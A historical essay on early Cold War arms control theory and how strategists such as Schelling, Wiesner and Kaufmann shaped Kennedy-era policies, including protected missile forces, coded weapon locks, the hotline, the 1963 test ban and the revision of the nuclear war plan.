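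Schelling wanted the two governments to prepare for such events together. They could decide in advance what evidence each would need and who would contact whom, which the 1963 hotline partly settled. He proposed keeping Soviet observers at strategic points around the United States, because there might be no time to choose them, brief them and fly them in once a crisis had begun. After an accident or a false alarm, they could reach the scene within hours and report home through channels that Moscow trusted. He also thought that leaders who ignored arms control in quiet times might suddenly want it if war seemed days away, and that they would need procedures and equipment already in place.

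Halperin focused more on the weapons themselves. In December 1961, he told the Harvard-Radcliffe World Federalists, a student group, that forces able to survive an attack and react slowly were probably a "safer defense against war" than total disarmament, according to The Harvard Crimson.

The third aim, limiting a war, led Schelling to consider how a general nuclear war could be stopped, which he said almost nobody discussed. Most people assumed that such a war would continue until both sides ran out of weapons. He thought an attacker would target the forces that could retaliate before it targeted cities, and might prefer to keep the enemy's population alive to bargain with. If the war had begun by mistake, both governments would have good reason to stop it.

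But they might be unable to do so. Schelling imagined the Soviet government sending an urgent message of surrender. It would have to prove that it had destroyed or given up its missiles, while the Americans worried that even an hour's pause might help an enemy who was lying. A country that surrendered on conditions might also need to keep some retaliatory weapons to make the victor honour those conditions. Ending a war would therefore require inspection, communications that still worked and some shared understanding from before the war. Schelling admitted that even discussing this was dangerous, because the Soviets might conclude that an attack need not be catastrophic.

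### How much would cheating matter?

American officials often asked whether inspectors could catch every violation of an agreement. Schelling and Wiesner were more interested in how much a violation would matter. As Schelling had argued in 1958, that depended on how many weapons the agreement allowed.

The following figures are illustrative. Two countries declare the same number of missiles, but one secretly keeps 20 more. That country then fires all its missiles at the other's, spreading them as evenly as possible. Each missile has a 30% chance of destroying its target.

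| Missiles each side declares | Missiles the cheater can fire | Average survivors without cheating | Average survivors with 20 hidden missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 220 | 140 | About 136 |
| 20 | 40 | 14 | About 10 |
| 5 | 25 | 3.5 | 0.8 |

With 200 missiles on each side, the cheater can attack 180 once and the other 20 twice. The average number of survivors is 180 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.7², or 135.8, only about four fewer than without cheating. With five on each side, the cheater can fire five times at each target, and the average number of survivors is 5 × 0.7⁵, or 0.84. The chance that none survives is about 40 per cent, compared with about a quarter of one per cent without the hidden missiles.

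This made the theorists wary of very deep cuts. A country with only a few missiles would have to worry that the other side had hidden some in a barn or railway tunnel. Schelling added that an arms race might be more violent if it started from a low level, because either side could quickly gain a decisive lead. As evidence he cited American "complacency" after Sputnik, which he attributed to the security of large existing forces. This was an odd example, because the public was alarmed about a missile gap.

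Kahn saw a related danger if an agreement collapsed. The country that rearmed faster might attack its rival to end the race for good. It would be most tempted in the first year or two, while the rival still had few weapons to retaliate with.

Wiesner accepted much of this reasoning and used it to plan reductions. He reported that physical evidence alone could not establish how much nuclear material a country had already produced, leaving an uncertainty of 50 to 500 large weapons. He therefore proposed that each side keep a force too big for any hidden weapons to destroy, and reduce it as inspection improved. He suggested starting with 100 to 400 weapons. He also wanted to ban effective missile defences, because they could upset the balance between forces of this size.

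In his example, each side has 200 missiles in silos. An attacker whose missiles typically miss by a mile would need 1,000 of them for a 90 per cent chance of reducing the other side to ten. Inspectors could hardly overlook a secret force of that size. He may have underestimated the number of missiles needed. He calculated that a five-megaton bomb could destroy such a silo from about 0.7 miles away. By the usual formula for accuracy, each missile would have about a 29 per cent chance of destroying its target, and 1,000 of them would leave about 37 silos intact.

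American officials later used a similar test. According to Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, the Nixon administration spent 1969 and 1970 looking for the lowest force level at which the Soviets could not hide a militarily important violation. This work preceded the 1972 agreements, which froze the number of offensive missiles and severely limited missile defences.

The cheating argument applies only to weapons an enemy can find. If a country has five missiles on a submarine that nobody can locate, another 20 enemy missiles do not make them less safe. The argument also does little to justify very large arsenals. In the table, a country with 200 missiles keeps most of them whether or not the other side cheats, so building thousands would add little protection against cheating.

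Schelling thought inspection could also slow an arms race by removing uncertainty. Suppose each side has 200 missiles and feels safe as long as the other has no more than twice as many. If both know the numbers, both can stop building. If one side fears that the other may have 600, it will want at least 300, and the other may then build more in response. The Soviet Union might therefore benefit if the Americans learned that it had fewer missiles than they feared. It would need a way to prove the total without revealing where the missiles were.

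### Comprehensive treaties, openness and law

Schelling and Halperin proposed no final goal for arms control, but Wiesner wanted retaliatory forces to shrink as an international authority grew, until countries kept only the forces they needed for internal order.

He also thought a comprehensive treaty might be easier to negotiate than a series of small ones. If the two sides agreed on a final goal and a timetable, they would not have to balance each step exactly, because no step would be permanent. A limited measure could also require almost as much inspection as a broad one. The system the West had proposed at Geneva in 1958 needed nearly instant communications because missiles fly so fast, whereas inspectors counting weapons could take days or weeks.

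The Soviets did not want to reveal their bases before disarmament, and the Americans did not want to disarm before inspection. Wiesner answered with a plan by Louis Sohn, a Harvard lawyer, under which inspectors would thoroughly search only part of each country at first. They would choose the areas unpredictably and search more of each country as disarmament proceeded.

Schelling agreed that a large package had one advantage, since a measure that favoured one side could offset another that favoured its rival. But he expected technology to make detailed provisions obsolete almost as soon as diplomats agreed on them. During the test ban talks, for example, scientists realised between two rounds of negotiation that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity.

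Edward Teller made this discovery central to his case against a test ban. He wrote that muffling could make the seismic signal 300 times weaker, and that monitoring muffled explosions above 20 kilotons would take 600 seismic stations in the Soviet Union alone, along with a very large number of inspections. A country could also test a bomb far out in space. He argued that democracies would obey the ban while dictatorships could test in secret. Teller doubted that arms control was the right first step toward peace, and he had more confidence in openness, including human contact and joint scientific work between countries.

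His technical doubts were reasonable, but he said less about what a country would gain from a secret test. Wiesner believed that both sides already had warheads good enough for any likely need while a treaty was coming into force. If so, a few hidden tests would probably not let either side disarm the other. Schelling thought it was not obvious whether more testing would favour retaliation or surprise attack, and complained that the public had hardly discussed this.

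Sohn and Arthur Larson, another lawyer, asked who would decide whether a country had broken an agreement. Sohn proposed a tribunal, perhaps with three Western, three Communist and three neutral judges. Governments would first have a chance to correct minor violations and punish the people responsible. Economic sanctions would follow if a state refused to comply. Sohn recognised that sanctions would have little effect on a superpower, so as a last resort the tribunal would release the other countries from the treaty and let them rearm. At that point his legal system depended on the same threat as Schelling's tacit restraint, that each side would stop cooperating if the other did.

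Larson hoped that law could do more. He wanted an international force of perhaps 500,000 to grow as national armies shrank. He also observed that governments had disobeyed only one final judgment of the International Court of Justice. This record is less impressive than it seems, because the court heard about one and a half disputes a year and countries generally chose whether to submit to it. Schelling wondered whether a world police force would face the familiar problems of deterrence, since an aggressor might doubt its threats or try to destroy it in a surprise attack.

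Larson's stronger criticism was that the strategists wrote about "A attacks B" as if wars began in the abstract, when most began with a particular quarrel. He listed the quarrels then in the news, including Berlin, Cuba and the border between China and India. Within about two years there were dangerous crises over Berlin and Cuba, and China and India had fought a war. Gavin has since criticized Schelling on similar grounds.

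### The case for unilateral disarmament

The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm made the case for the United States giving up nuclear weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. He conceded that neither government would disarm unilaterally soon, but he thought the argument could free people from habits of thought that had produced only deadlock.

Fromm believed that even successful deterrence would damage the countries that relied on it. People who lived for years under the threat of destruction, and planned to destroy others, would become frightened and callous and would lose the values they were supposed to be defending. He endorsed George Kennan's refusal to help make women and children "hostages for the behavior of their own governments". This directly challenged Schelling, who had described mutual deterrence as an exchange of hostages and recommended it. In his essay, Schelling's only moral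 reply was that such an arrangement made war less likely.

Fromm also thought that Americans misjudged the danger of a Soviet attack. He regarded the Soviet Union as a conservative state run by a privileged class, with no economic need for conquest. If it occupied Western Europe, he thought, it would have to use tanks against protesting workers, which could encourage revolt in its own empire. Fromm admitted that the Soviets might exploit American disarmament to expand in Asia and Africa. He complained that strategists planned for anything the Soviets could possibly do and gave too little thought to what they would probably do.

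The disarmers' best argument was that deterrence has to work every year, so even a small annual risk adds up. Kahn, who did not favour disarmament, wrote that even a one in 100 chance of accidental war each year would be unacceptable, because the situation could not continue indefinitely. At that rate, the chance of at least one such war is about 40 per cent over 50 years, and at one in ten a year it is about 65 per cent over ten years. Kahn stressed that nobody could estimate the real figure. Fromm cited Kahn's own doubt that the world could survive several decades of an uncontrolled arms race.

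Schelling replied that disarmament had to last too. People would still know how to make nuclear weapons, and a disarmed country could start building them again. If governments were wise enough to abolish their weapons and never rebuild them, they might also be wise enough to keep weapons without using them. He said that people who thought disarmament was achievable but peace with arms was impossible might be using a "double standard".

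This is a good argument against the view that disarmament would be permanently safe, but it does not show that deterrence is safer. If disarmament failed, countries would start with few weapons and might have months or years to negotiate before they had many. If deterrence failed, they could fire hundreds of missiles within hours. Disarmament might therefore fail more often than deterrence and still do less harm. Schelling could answer that the first country to rearm would be tempted to attack while its rival was helpless. Neither side had the evidence to compare these risks.

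For the near future, Fromm recommended a plan much closer to Schelling's ideas. He borrowed it from the psychologist Charles Osgood, who wanted the United States to take a series of limited steps without waiting for a bargain. Fromm's examples included stopping nuclear tests, withdrawing from a military base and reducing troops. The government would announce each step in advance and say what response it hoped for. Each step had to involve a real but tolerable military sacrifice.

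Schelling also wanted governments to act first and invite the other side to follow. But he looked for restraints that served each side's own interest, and he expected each side to continue its restraint only as long as the other matched it. Osgood and Fromm wanted a visible sacrifice, which they hoped would reduce Soviet suspicion and make larger steps possible.

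## Who took office in 1961 and who stayed outside

When Kennedy became president on 20 January 1961, many of the people who had argued about stability at Harvard, MIT and RAND were about to go to work for him. Their colleagues and friends Schelling, Halperin and Wohlstetter, the three best-known authors, advised the government part-time instead of taking office. The strategists' ideas also reached the administration through their advice to Kennedy's campaign and the books and papers they gave to officials.

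### Advice to the campaign

Harvard professors had been supplying Kennedy with information and ideas since 1952. In 1960 the New York Times reported an estimate that about half of the hundred or so academics helping the Democrats came from Harvard, according to Elven's 1991 undergraduate thesis, *Was the Harvard-Kennedy Connection a Myth?*

Paul Nitze's advice to Kennedy is the easiest to trace. Nitze had run the State Department's policy planning staff under President Truman and helped write the Gaither report. He supported Hubert Humphrey for the nomination until Humphrey lost the West Virginia primary, then turned to Kennedy. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, Kennedy then asked him for a report on defence. Nitze and his co-authors delivered "Basic Strategic Judgments" on 9 November, the day after the election. They asked whether the United States should be able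 to win a nuclear war or only to stop the Soviet Union from winning one, and found the question hard to answer. They also wanted a senior official for nuclear matters who would report to the president through the secretary of state.

William Foster, who had led the American delegation at Geneva in 1958, took a post much like this one in the autumn of 1961, when Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Nitze's report did not necessarily lead to the agency's creation, since two months before Nitze delivered it, Humphrey had written in *Daedalus* about how to organise the government's arms control work.

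### The appointments

The table lists the main appointments of 1961. "Seminar" means the Harvard-MIT faculty seminar of autumn 1960.

| Person | Background | Post | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGeorge Bundy | Harvard dean; seminar | President's special assistant for national security | January 1961 |
| Walt Rostow | MIT economic historian; seminar | Bundy's deputy | January 1961 |
| Carl Kaysen | Harvard economist; seminar | National Security Council staff, then Bundy's deputy | March 1961, full-time from the end of May |
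| Jerome Wiesner | MIT engineer; seminar | President's science adviser | Early 1961 |
| Abram Chayes | Harvard lawyer; seminar | Legal adviser, State Department | Early 1961 |
| Paul Nitze | Former State Department official | Assistant secretary of defense for international security affairs | January 1961 |
| Henry Rowen | RAND economist; seminar | Nitze's deputy | Early 1961 |
| Charles Hitch | Head of economics at RAND | Comptroller, Defense Department | Early 1961 |
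| Alain Enthoven | RAND economist | Deputy comptroller for systems analysis | 1961, after a year in another Pentagon office |
| John McNaughton | Harvard lawyer; seminar | Nitze's deputy for arms control | October 1961 |
| William Foster | Business executive; Gaither panel | Director, Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Autumn 1961 |

The RAND economists went to the Pentagon, and the Cambridge professors went mostly to the White House and the State Department. Rowen, who worked with Wohlstetter on the base study, belonged to both groups.

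Bundy got his post partly by luck. Kennedy had offered Nitze a choice of three jobs, including national security adviser, which Nitze turned down because he thought it unimportant. Bundy made it one of the most powerful positions in the government. SNAC's *Bundy, McGeorge, 1919-1996* records that he was a registered Republican who had once advised Thomas Dewey's presidential campaign. As dean, he had helped found the Harvard centre where Schelling worked.

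Rostow left the White House late in 1961 to run policy planning at the State Department (Nitze's biography puts Rostow there by April, which is too early). Kaysen succeeded him as Bundy's deputy. In a 1980s interview for GBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Kaysen recalled that he had started in March, travelling to Washington whenever he was not teaching. He remembered his colleagues working on particular problems rather than theory. The problems included what the war plans contained, how many missiles to buy, and what the secretary of defense should tell Congress about the budget.

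Kennedy came to worry about how many professors he was hiring. Orville Freeman, his secretary of agriculture, joked that he got the job because Harvard had no school of agriculture. Elven cites Arthur Schlesinger, a Harvard historian on the White House staff, who wrote that the president feared "overdoing appointments from Cambridge" and for a time stopped making them.

Nitze wanted to be deputy secretary of defense. Robert McNamara, the new secretary, insisted on choosing his own deputy and picked Roswell Gilpatric, so Nitze agreed to run the office of International Security Affairs instead. The office handled the Pentagon's dealings with allies and the State Department, and Nitze reported directly to McNamara. With Rowen and later McNaughton working under Nitze, the office became the main center of arms control thinking in the Defense Department.

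Enthoven had reached the Pentagon before the election. In the LBJ Presidential Library's *Oral History Transcript* (1968), he recalled being frustrated at RAND in 1959 because he thought he and his colleagues were doing good studies of important problems that "seemed to be ending up in the files". Hitch, his superior, suggested that he take a year's leave and see the Pentagon for himself, and Enthoven started work in its research and engineering office in May 1960. When McNamara chose Hitch as comptroller, Hitch telephoned Enthoven almost immediately and asked him to help reform the department's management.

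Enthoven was about thirty. He met Kennedy only once, in June 1963, when the president gave him a medal. His influence depended on Hitch and McNamara, who used his work.

### The consultants

Schelling became a consultant to the State Department, according to GBH's *Interview with Thomas Schelling, 1986* (1986). He also designed war games about Berlin, where the Soviet Union was threatening Western access. Kaysen remembered playing one of them over an intense weekend at Camp David, the president's retreat, with himself as Khrushchev and McNaughton as Kennedy. In the game, East Berliners rebelled and West German police rushed to help them. Kaysen thought the most interesting thing was that the game did not escalate, because he and McNaughton conspired in their roles to put the trouble down. The game let officials try out the tacit cooperation between enemies that Schelling described in his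 essays, even if they had not read them.

Halperin was a consultant to the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1966, according to *Arms Control Policy and the National Security Council* (Daalder and Destler 2001), the record of a discussion among former officials. He said in the discussion that he had worked on arms control, including the test ban. He didn't become a deputy assistant secretary until the second half of the decade, probably largely because he was only 22 when Kennedy took office.

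Wohlstetter stayed at RAND and advised the administration from there. Why he stayed is less clear, but he had less need than most to move to Washington, because Rowen, Hitch and Enthoven had worked with him at RAND and knew his methods.

William Kaufmann, another RAND strategist, came to the Pentagon as a consultant in 1961. He wrote speeches, reports and memoranda for McNamara and later served six more secretaries of defense. Li (2016), in a student thesis on his career, reports that Kaufmann called himself a "ghost-writer" but had the independence to shape policy through his drafts. Kaysen's recollections support the view that drafting could shape policy, because he considered the secretary's annual budget message to Congress the most important single statement of the administration's strategy.

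It is less clear why Schelling did not take office himself. In one widely repeated story, the Defense Department offered him a job in 1964, when he and McNaughton were both teaching at Harvard. Schelling suggested McNaughton instead and promised to advise him on weapons and strategy.

The date must be wrong. The JFK Library (1964) lists McNaughton as a deputy assistant secretary of defense from 1961 to 1962 and as the department's general counsel from 1962 to 1964. The witness list for a Senate Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee hearing, held during the Congress of 1961 and 1962, includes Nitze and also gives McNaughton's title as general counsel.

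The story fits 1961 better than 1964. Schelling and McNaughton had been friends since they worked on the Marshall Plan in Paris, and in the autumn of 1960 Schelling encouraged McNaughton to join the seminar, according to *Harvard, Havana and Nukes* (2010), a biographical account of McNaughton. After Kennedy's inauguration, McNaughton took leave from Harvard and went to the Pentagon, first as a consultant and then, from October, as Nitze's deputy for arms control. *When the world's at stake*, a tribute to Schelling in War on the Rocks, calls McNaughton his protégé. The 1964 date may come from McNaughton's later promotion to Nitze's old post as assistant secretary. Schelling clearly helped bring McNaughton into the field, but the evidence that Schelling first refused the same job is much weaker, and *Harvard, Havana and Nukes* does not mention the offer.

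Schelling did explain why he later refused a post at the State Department. Under President Johnson, the department wanted someone to help its leaders plan foreign programmes across several agencies. Rostow wrote in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Rostow) to President Johnson* that everyone consulted thought Hitch and Schelling were the two best candidates. Hitch was unavailable. Schelling was to start part-time and work full-time from June, with a presidential appointment. Harvard gave him leave, but in 1967 he decided not to go. Jones reported in Harvard's student newspaper, in *Schelling Rejects State Dept. Post, Will Stay Here*, that Schelling said the department's organisation was too complex for him to develop a system for this planning in one year.

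That explanation doesn't establish what he thought in 1961, but it suggests that he judged an office by what he could finish in it. Consulting let him work for more than one department and keep his professorship. Henry Kissinger, his Harvard colleague, described the drawbacks of consulting in *The Necessity for Choice*, a book of the time that Elven discusses. Kissinger wrote that officials ask an outside expert to solve problems they have already defined and seldom let him help choose the goals. He thought an expert had no effect if he stayed too independent of officials, but ended up serving the routine he should be questioning if he stayed too close to them.

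### Books and papers

Schelling recalled that he and Halperin got *Strategy and Arms Control* to Kennedy's officials within two weeks of the inauguration on 20 January 1961. David Atkinson, a historian of the Harvard centre, reports this in his tribute for Epicenter and comments that one can rarely trace the influence of academic research on an administration so clearly.

The claim rests on an interview that Schelling gave in 2005, more than forty years later. It is plausible, because the authors knew the officials personally and had good reason to hurry. But it shows only that the officials received the book, not that they read it or changed their minds. Many of them had already discussed its chapters in the seminar. Bundy, Rostow, Rowen, Kaysen and Chayes did not need a printed copy to learn what Schelling thought. The book was probably more useful to people who had not attended, since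 it gave them the same vocabulary as their colleagues.

Hitch's book had a more direct effect on his own career. In 1960 he and Roland McKean, also of RAND, had published *The Economics of Defense in the Nuclear Age*, which argued that commanders should compare the cost and effectiveness of each way of doing a job before choosing one. Time's *Brains Behind the Muscle* called it "a brain-numbing tome", but it was in effect a plan for the department Hitch was about to help run. McNamara, who was looking for a comptroller, was impressed by senior officials' praise for Hitch and told him, "Your dossier is the fullest."

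Elven compared the work of Schelling and Kissinger with the policies and statements of Kennedy's officials. She concluded that Harvard had some influence, but less than she had expected, and that this influence was more generally academic than specific to Harvard. She was not studying the RAND economists, so her finding is not evidence against their influence.

### Why they could enter in 1961

The change of party emptied the senior posts. Eisenhower had preferred successful businessmen, while Kennedy liked academics. But Enthoven had joined the government under Eisenhower, Wiesner had already advised the White House on science, and Bundy was a Republican. The election therefore did more to move these people from advisory roles into positions of authority than to give them their first access to government.

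McNamara created the demand for economists. He had worked on the statistics of American bombing during the Second World War and later became president of the Ford Motor Company. He believed careful calculation could settle most disputes. When Nitze complained to him that scientists gave conflicting advice about how to detect nuclear tests, McNamara told him to write fifty important questions on fifty cards, bring together the experts on each, and then make fifty decisions. Nitze did so, and later admitted several of the decisions had been wrong.

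Hitch's main reform was to arrange the defence budget by mission. The Navy's missile submarines and the Air Force's land-based missiles had appeared in separate service budgets, although both existed to retaliate against a Soviet attack. Hitch put them together so that McNamara could compare them.

Wohlstetter had compared bomber bases by the cost of each bomber that would survive an attack, and the comptroller's office now applied this method to the whole defence budget. Suppose a billion dollars buys either 100 missiles on land or 50 at sea, and an attack would leave 40 of the land missiles or 45 of the sea missiles. Each surviving missile then costs $25 million on land and about $22 million at sea, although the land missiles cost half as much to buy.

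McNamara also expected his staff to put the country's interests before the department's. Enthoven recalled that most people in the Pentagon saw their job as advancing their own project or service. When officials from other agencies treated McNamara's staff as the Pentagon's advocates, he would answer that he was a cabinet officer of the United States, responsible to the president and the government as a whole.

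Personal ties decided which economists and professors got the jobs. Hitch telephoned Enthoven, Schelling introduced McNaughton to arms control, and Bundy's deputies were men he knew from Cambridge. McNamara remembered it differently, saying "We reached out far and wide to find the best and the brightest" and giving Rhodes scholars and people from the Harvard law review as examples. McNaughton had both credentials. Even a wide search for people with such credentials will mostly find people who already know one another.

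### The officers' resistance

Many senior officers disliked the newcomers. *Time* reported that most admirals and generals were studying Hitch warily. Curtis LeMay, who became the Air Force's chief of staff in 1961, had an older quarrel with Nitze. In an official survey after the war, Nitze had criticised LeMay's bombing of Japan. On a visit to SAC's headquarters, Nitze apparently lectured LeMay on Bernard Brodie's argument that atomic weapons should deter wars, not win them. An unnamed general, possibly LeMay, soon told *Newsweek* that Nitze wanted to "throw the A-bombs out and fight with bayonets". Nitze in fact thought nuclear superiority was necessary but insufficient.

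Some of the hostility was about professional standing. The Pentagon's official history, quoted in *How Robert McNamara forced a policy of “program birth control”* (2020) on the defence procurement blog Acquisition Talk, says that financial managers in all the services felt McNamara's methods called their objectivity into question. They had grounds for this, since according to *Civilian Control*, a scholarly chapter on his management, he thought the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, were defending parochial interests. Acquisition Talk adds the practical complaint that the new system kept the Navy from adopting new technology quickly, because no program could begin until analysts had studied its whole life on paper.

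Individual civilians could win officers over. Time's *The Pentagon's Whiz Kids* reported that Adam Yarmolinsky, McNamara's special assistant, earned some grudging respect by making an unplanned parachute jump with an Army unit he was inspecting. The press called McNamara's young analysts the "Whiz Kids".

The officers could not keep the analysts out or stop the new budget system. Enthoven's office grew, and he became an assistant secretary in 1965. McNaughton was also promoted, although his views on arms control had been unpopular in Washington when he arrived, according to The Harvard Crimson's *John T. McNaughton*.

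The military was better at limiting what the civilians did. In May 1961 officials drafted a statement of military policy that called for responding to Soviet provocations without nuclear weapons at first. The White House liked this emphasis, but discussion ended soon after McNamara reportedly decided a finished paper was not worth "six-eight weeks of arguing inside the Pentagon". The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VIII* suggests he may have been thinking of the Joint Chiefs' opposition. Schelling thought any secretary of defense would find it hard to carry out his own nuclear strategy, partly because officers saw fighting wars as their own business.

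The Air Force also affected the number of missiles. Kaysen recalled that it asked for perhaps as many as 10,000. McNamara asked for 1,000 land-based Minuteman missiles, while Kaysen and Wiesner, who were on the president's staff, calculated that 500 or 600 would be enough. They argued at length with Hitch and Enthoven, whom Kaysen remembered as serious and fair opponents, and lost. Kaysen thought that McNamara's number reflected the analysis but also Kennedy's campaign promises about the missile gap and the Air Force's demands.

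## Which policies changed, and whether the strategists changed them

Kaysen and Wiesner lost the argument over how many missiles to buy, but everyone involved wanted missiles that could survive an attack. By the end of 1963 the Kennedy administration had also ordered locks for nuclear weapons in Europe, rewritten the war plan, opened a direct line to Moscow and signed a test ban. Some of these decisions go back to a paper by one of the strategists. For others, the idea came from elsewhere, or a crisis influenced the decision more than any paper did.

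### Protected missile forces

On 28 March 1961 Kennedy sent Congress his changes to Eisenhower's last defence budget. He raised the planned number of Polaris submarines from 19 to 29, expanded the capacity to build Minuteman missiles and put about half of SAC's bombers on fifteen-minute alert. He told Congress that enough American weapons had to survive a first strike and get through Soviet defences to inflict unacceptable losses. Both requirements are among Wohlstetter's six hurdles, and his former colleagues Hitch and Enthoven worked on the budget.

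The weapons were older than the administration. The Navy had begun Polaris in 1956, and the first submarine went on patrol two months before Kennedy took office. A collection from the National Security Archive (2020), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents, includes a Navy report from the 1950s on the possibility that Polaris might become the central American deterrent. The Navy wanted a share of the nuclear mission, and new solid fuels had made small missiles practical.

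The strategists had more influence on how officials chose between weapons. Schelling told Congress in 1969 that the vulnerability of retaliatory forces had become "the primary criterion for the selection of a weapons system itself". The political scientist Emanuel Adler quotes this testimony in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) to support his view that a community of American experts created arms control. Schelling was describing his own side's success, but the record largely supports his claim. After the earliest Atlas missiles, the United States put its long-range missiles in underground shelters or submarines. Kennedy also cut back the B-70, a supersonic bomber that would have been as exposed on the ground as the B-47, although Eisenhower had already tried to cut it.

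### Coded locks

Coded locks have a clearer origin. Fred Iklé, a social scientist at RAND, proposed putting locks on the weapons themselves in *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (October 1958). He also wanted more use of sensors that would keep a warhead from exploding except in the conditions of an authorised attack.

The pressure to act came from concern about American nuclear weapons stationed with allied forces in Europe. American law required Americans to keep custody of the weapons, but in practice a single American sentry might be guarding an allied aircraft with a bomb already aboard. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy saw such arrangements on a tour of bases in late 1960 and complained to the new president. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy wondered whether the arrangements "actually conformed to law". He and Bundy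 stopped sending more weapons to the allies until officials had begun planning for locks. The Joint Chiefs had considered the weapons in Europe adequately safe.

Wiesner's memorandum to Kennedy of 29 May 1962, printed with the order in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), distinguished four purposes that a lock might serve, in order of difficulty:

- stopping one deranged person from using a weapon
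- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- stopping American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or a battle
- making a weapon useless to a group or government that seized it

Existing precautions partly achieved the first purpose. Nobody could fully achieve the last until engineers designed a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

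The available equipment was fairly simple. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. On some bombs that could not easily take this device, a combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug. Troops would store the plugs for these bombs, for short-range missiles and for nuclear artillery shells in safes that could destroy their contents. Wiesner had no solution yet for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for infantry to use near the front.

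He offered Kennedy five programmes. The cheapest would cost $2.9 million, finish in June 1963, and cover the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied aircraft kept on alert. On 6 June Kennedy chose the most complete, which would cover every weapon assigned to NATO, including those in American hands, for $23.4 million by August 1964.

How much control the locks gave Kennedy depended on who held the combinations. Wiesner noted that commanders could give the combination to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would return both readiness and risk to what they were before the locks. He still expected the locks to give "probably decisive" protection against a deranged individual.

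The strategists have a good claim to credit for the locks, because Iklé wrote before the congressional tour and Wiesner came from the Cambridge seminars. Engineers at the weapons laboratories have a claim too, since those at Sandia built the locks. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) treats control over the use of weapons as a discipline that grew up inside the weapons programme, alongside safety and security. The committee's complaint also gave Kennedy more reason to hurry.

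### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency

Kennedy signed the law creating the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on 26 September 1961, a year after *Daedalus* published Humphrey's essay on how to organise such work. Politicians had already been moving in this direction. Humphrey had led a Senate subcommittee on disarmament since 1955, Eisenhower had set up a small disarmament office in the State Department in 1960, and Kennedy had proposed an arms control research institute during his campaign. A permanent agency also met Killian's request, made after the Geneva conference, for sustained study within the government.

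John McCloy, a Republican banker who was Kennedy's disarmament adviser, guided the bill through Congress. That August he and Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator on nuclear testing, were also preparing a new disarmament plan, as their correspondence in the State Department's *List of Documents* shows. Kennedy presented the plan to the United Nations the day before he signed the bill. The plan called for general and complete disarmament in stages, the goal that arms control theorists had been trying to replace. In his 1969 testimony, Schelling recalled the "fantasy and pretense" of such plans at the start of the decade.

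The administration's bill had called the new body a disarmament agency, and Congress added "arms control" to the name, which shows how far the term had spread by 1961. Adler notes that the book version of the *Daedalus* issue sold out its first printing of 20,000 copies, a large number for so technical a subject. But the agency owed its existence mostly to senators and to a president who wanted to compete with Soviet disarmament proposals.

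### The hotline

Schelling had written about the danger of poor communication in a 1960 article for Air Force Magazine. One of the novels he discussed was Pat Frank's *Alas, Babylon*, in which the Americans learn in advance that the Soviet Union is willing to go to war. Schelling observed that they can neither use the warning to attack first nor persuade the Soviets that the secret is out and the attack will probably fail. According to Gavin's essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Schelling treated surprise attack, accidental war and miscalculation as a single problem in a 1961 government report.

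Other people had also suggested a direct line, including planners at the State Department and Jess Gorkin, the editor of the magazine *Parade*, who began a public campaign for one in 1960. The American and Soviet governments acted only after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when a long letter from Khrushchev to Kennedy took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. Khrushchev announced later decisions over the radio to save time. The two governments agreed to set up a teleprinter link on 20 June 1963.

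Schelling had warned that leaders would want such equipment once war seemed close, when it would be too late to install it. The 1962 crisis bore this out and also determined when the hotline was set up. The theorists helped officials see the hotline as a serious precaution when it might have looked like a publicity stunt, but the idea was obvious enough that officials could have thought of it after the crisis without their help.

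### The Limited Test Ban Treaty

The idea of a test ban did not come from the strategists. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped fallout on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and in April the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Scientists and protest groups took up the cause because they feared fallout, and public pressure helped persuade Eisenhower to open talks in 1958. *Daedalus* was divided over a test ban.

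The negotiators disagreed mainly about how many inspections each side could make of suspicious earth tremors. Early in 1963 Washington wanted seven a year and Khrushchev offered two or three. They avoided the problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. The treaty, signed on 5 August 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Kaysen and McNaughton, who were members of the Harvard-MIT seminar, went to Moscow with the American delegation and helped to negotiate the agreement, though others had thought of it first.

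The treaty reduced fallout but did little for stability as Schelling defined it, since both countries kept improving their warheads through underground tests. Marc Trachtenberg, whose account Gavin follows, explains the treaty as part of a political settlement in which the United States would keep West Germany from acquiring its own nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union would stop pressing its demands on West Berlin. West Germany signed the treaty in August, which made developing a bomb harder. This account explains the timing better than arms control theory does, because the idea of a ban was already nine years old.

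### The nuclear war plan

Kennedy inherited a war plan called SIOP-62 (Single Integrated Operational Plan). If the whole force took part, the United States would send more than 3,000 nuclear weapons against the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe in what amounted to one attack, and the plan made little provision for holding any of them back. Eisenhower already had doubts about it. Kistiakowsky, by then his science adviser, visited SAC's headquarters in November 1960 and reported that the planners had assigned far more weapons than the targets required.

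William Kaufmann offered McNamara an alternative soon after the inauguration. Under his plan, American forces would attack Soviet nuclear forces first, spare the cities and keep a reserve, so that the Soviet government would still have something to lose and a reason to stop. McNamara ordered new plans that spring. The Berlin crisis then made the problem urgent.

Carl Kaysen criticised the existing plan in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a White House memorandum of 5 September to General Maxwell Taylor, the president's military representative. He wrote that the plan rested on two concepts that might not suit the Berlin crisis. A summary with the same title, which reached Taylor two days later, set out Kaysen's alternative for the opening attack, in which a small, carefully coordinated American force would surprise the Soviet Union and destroy the bombers and missiles that could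 reach the United States.

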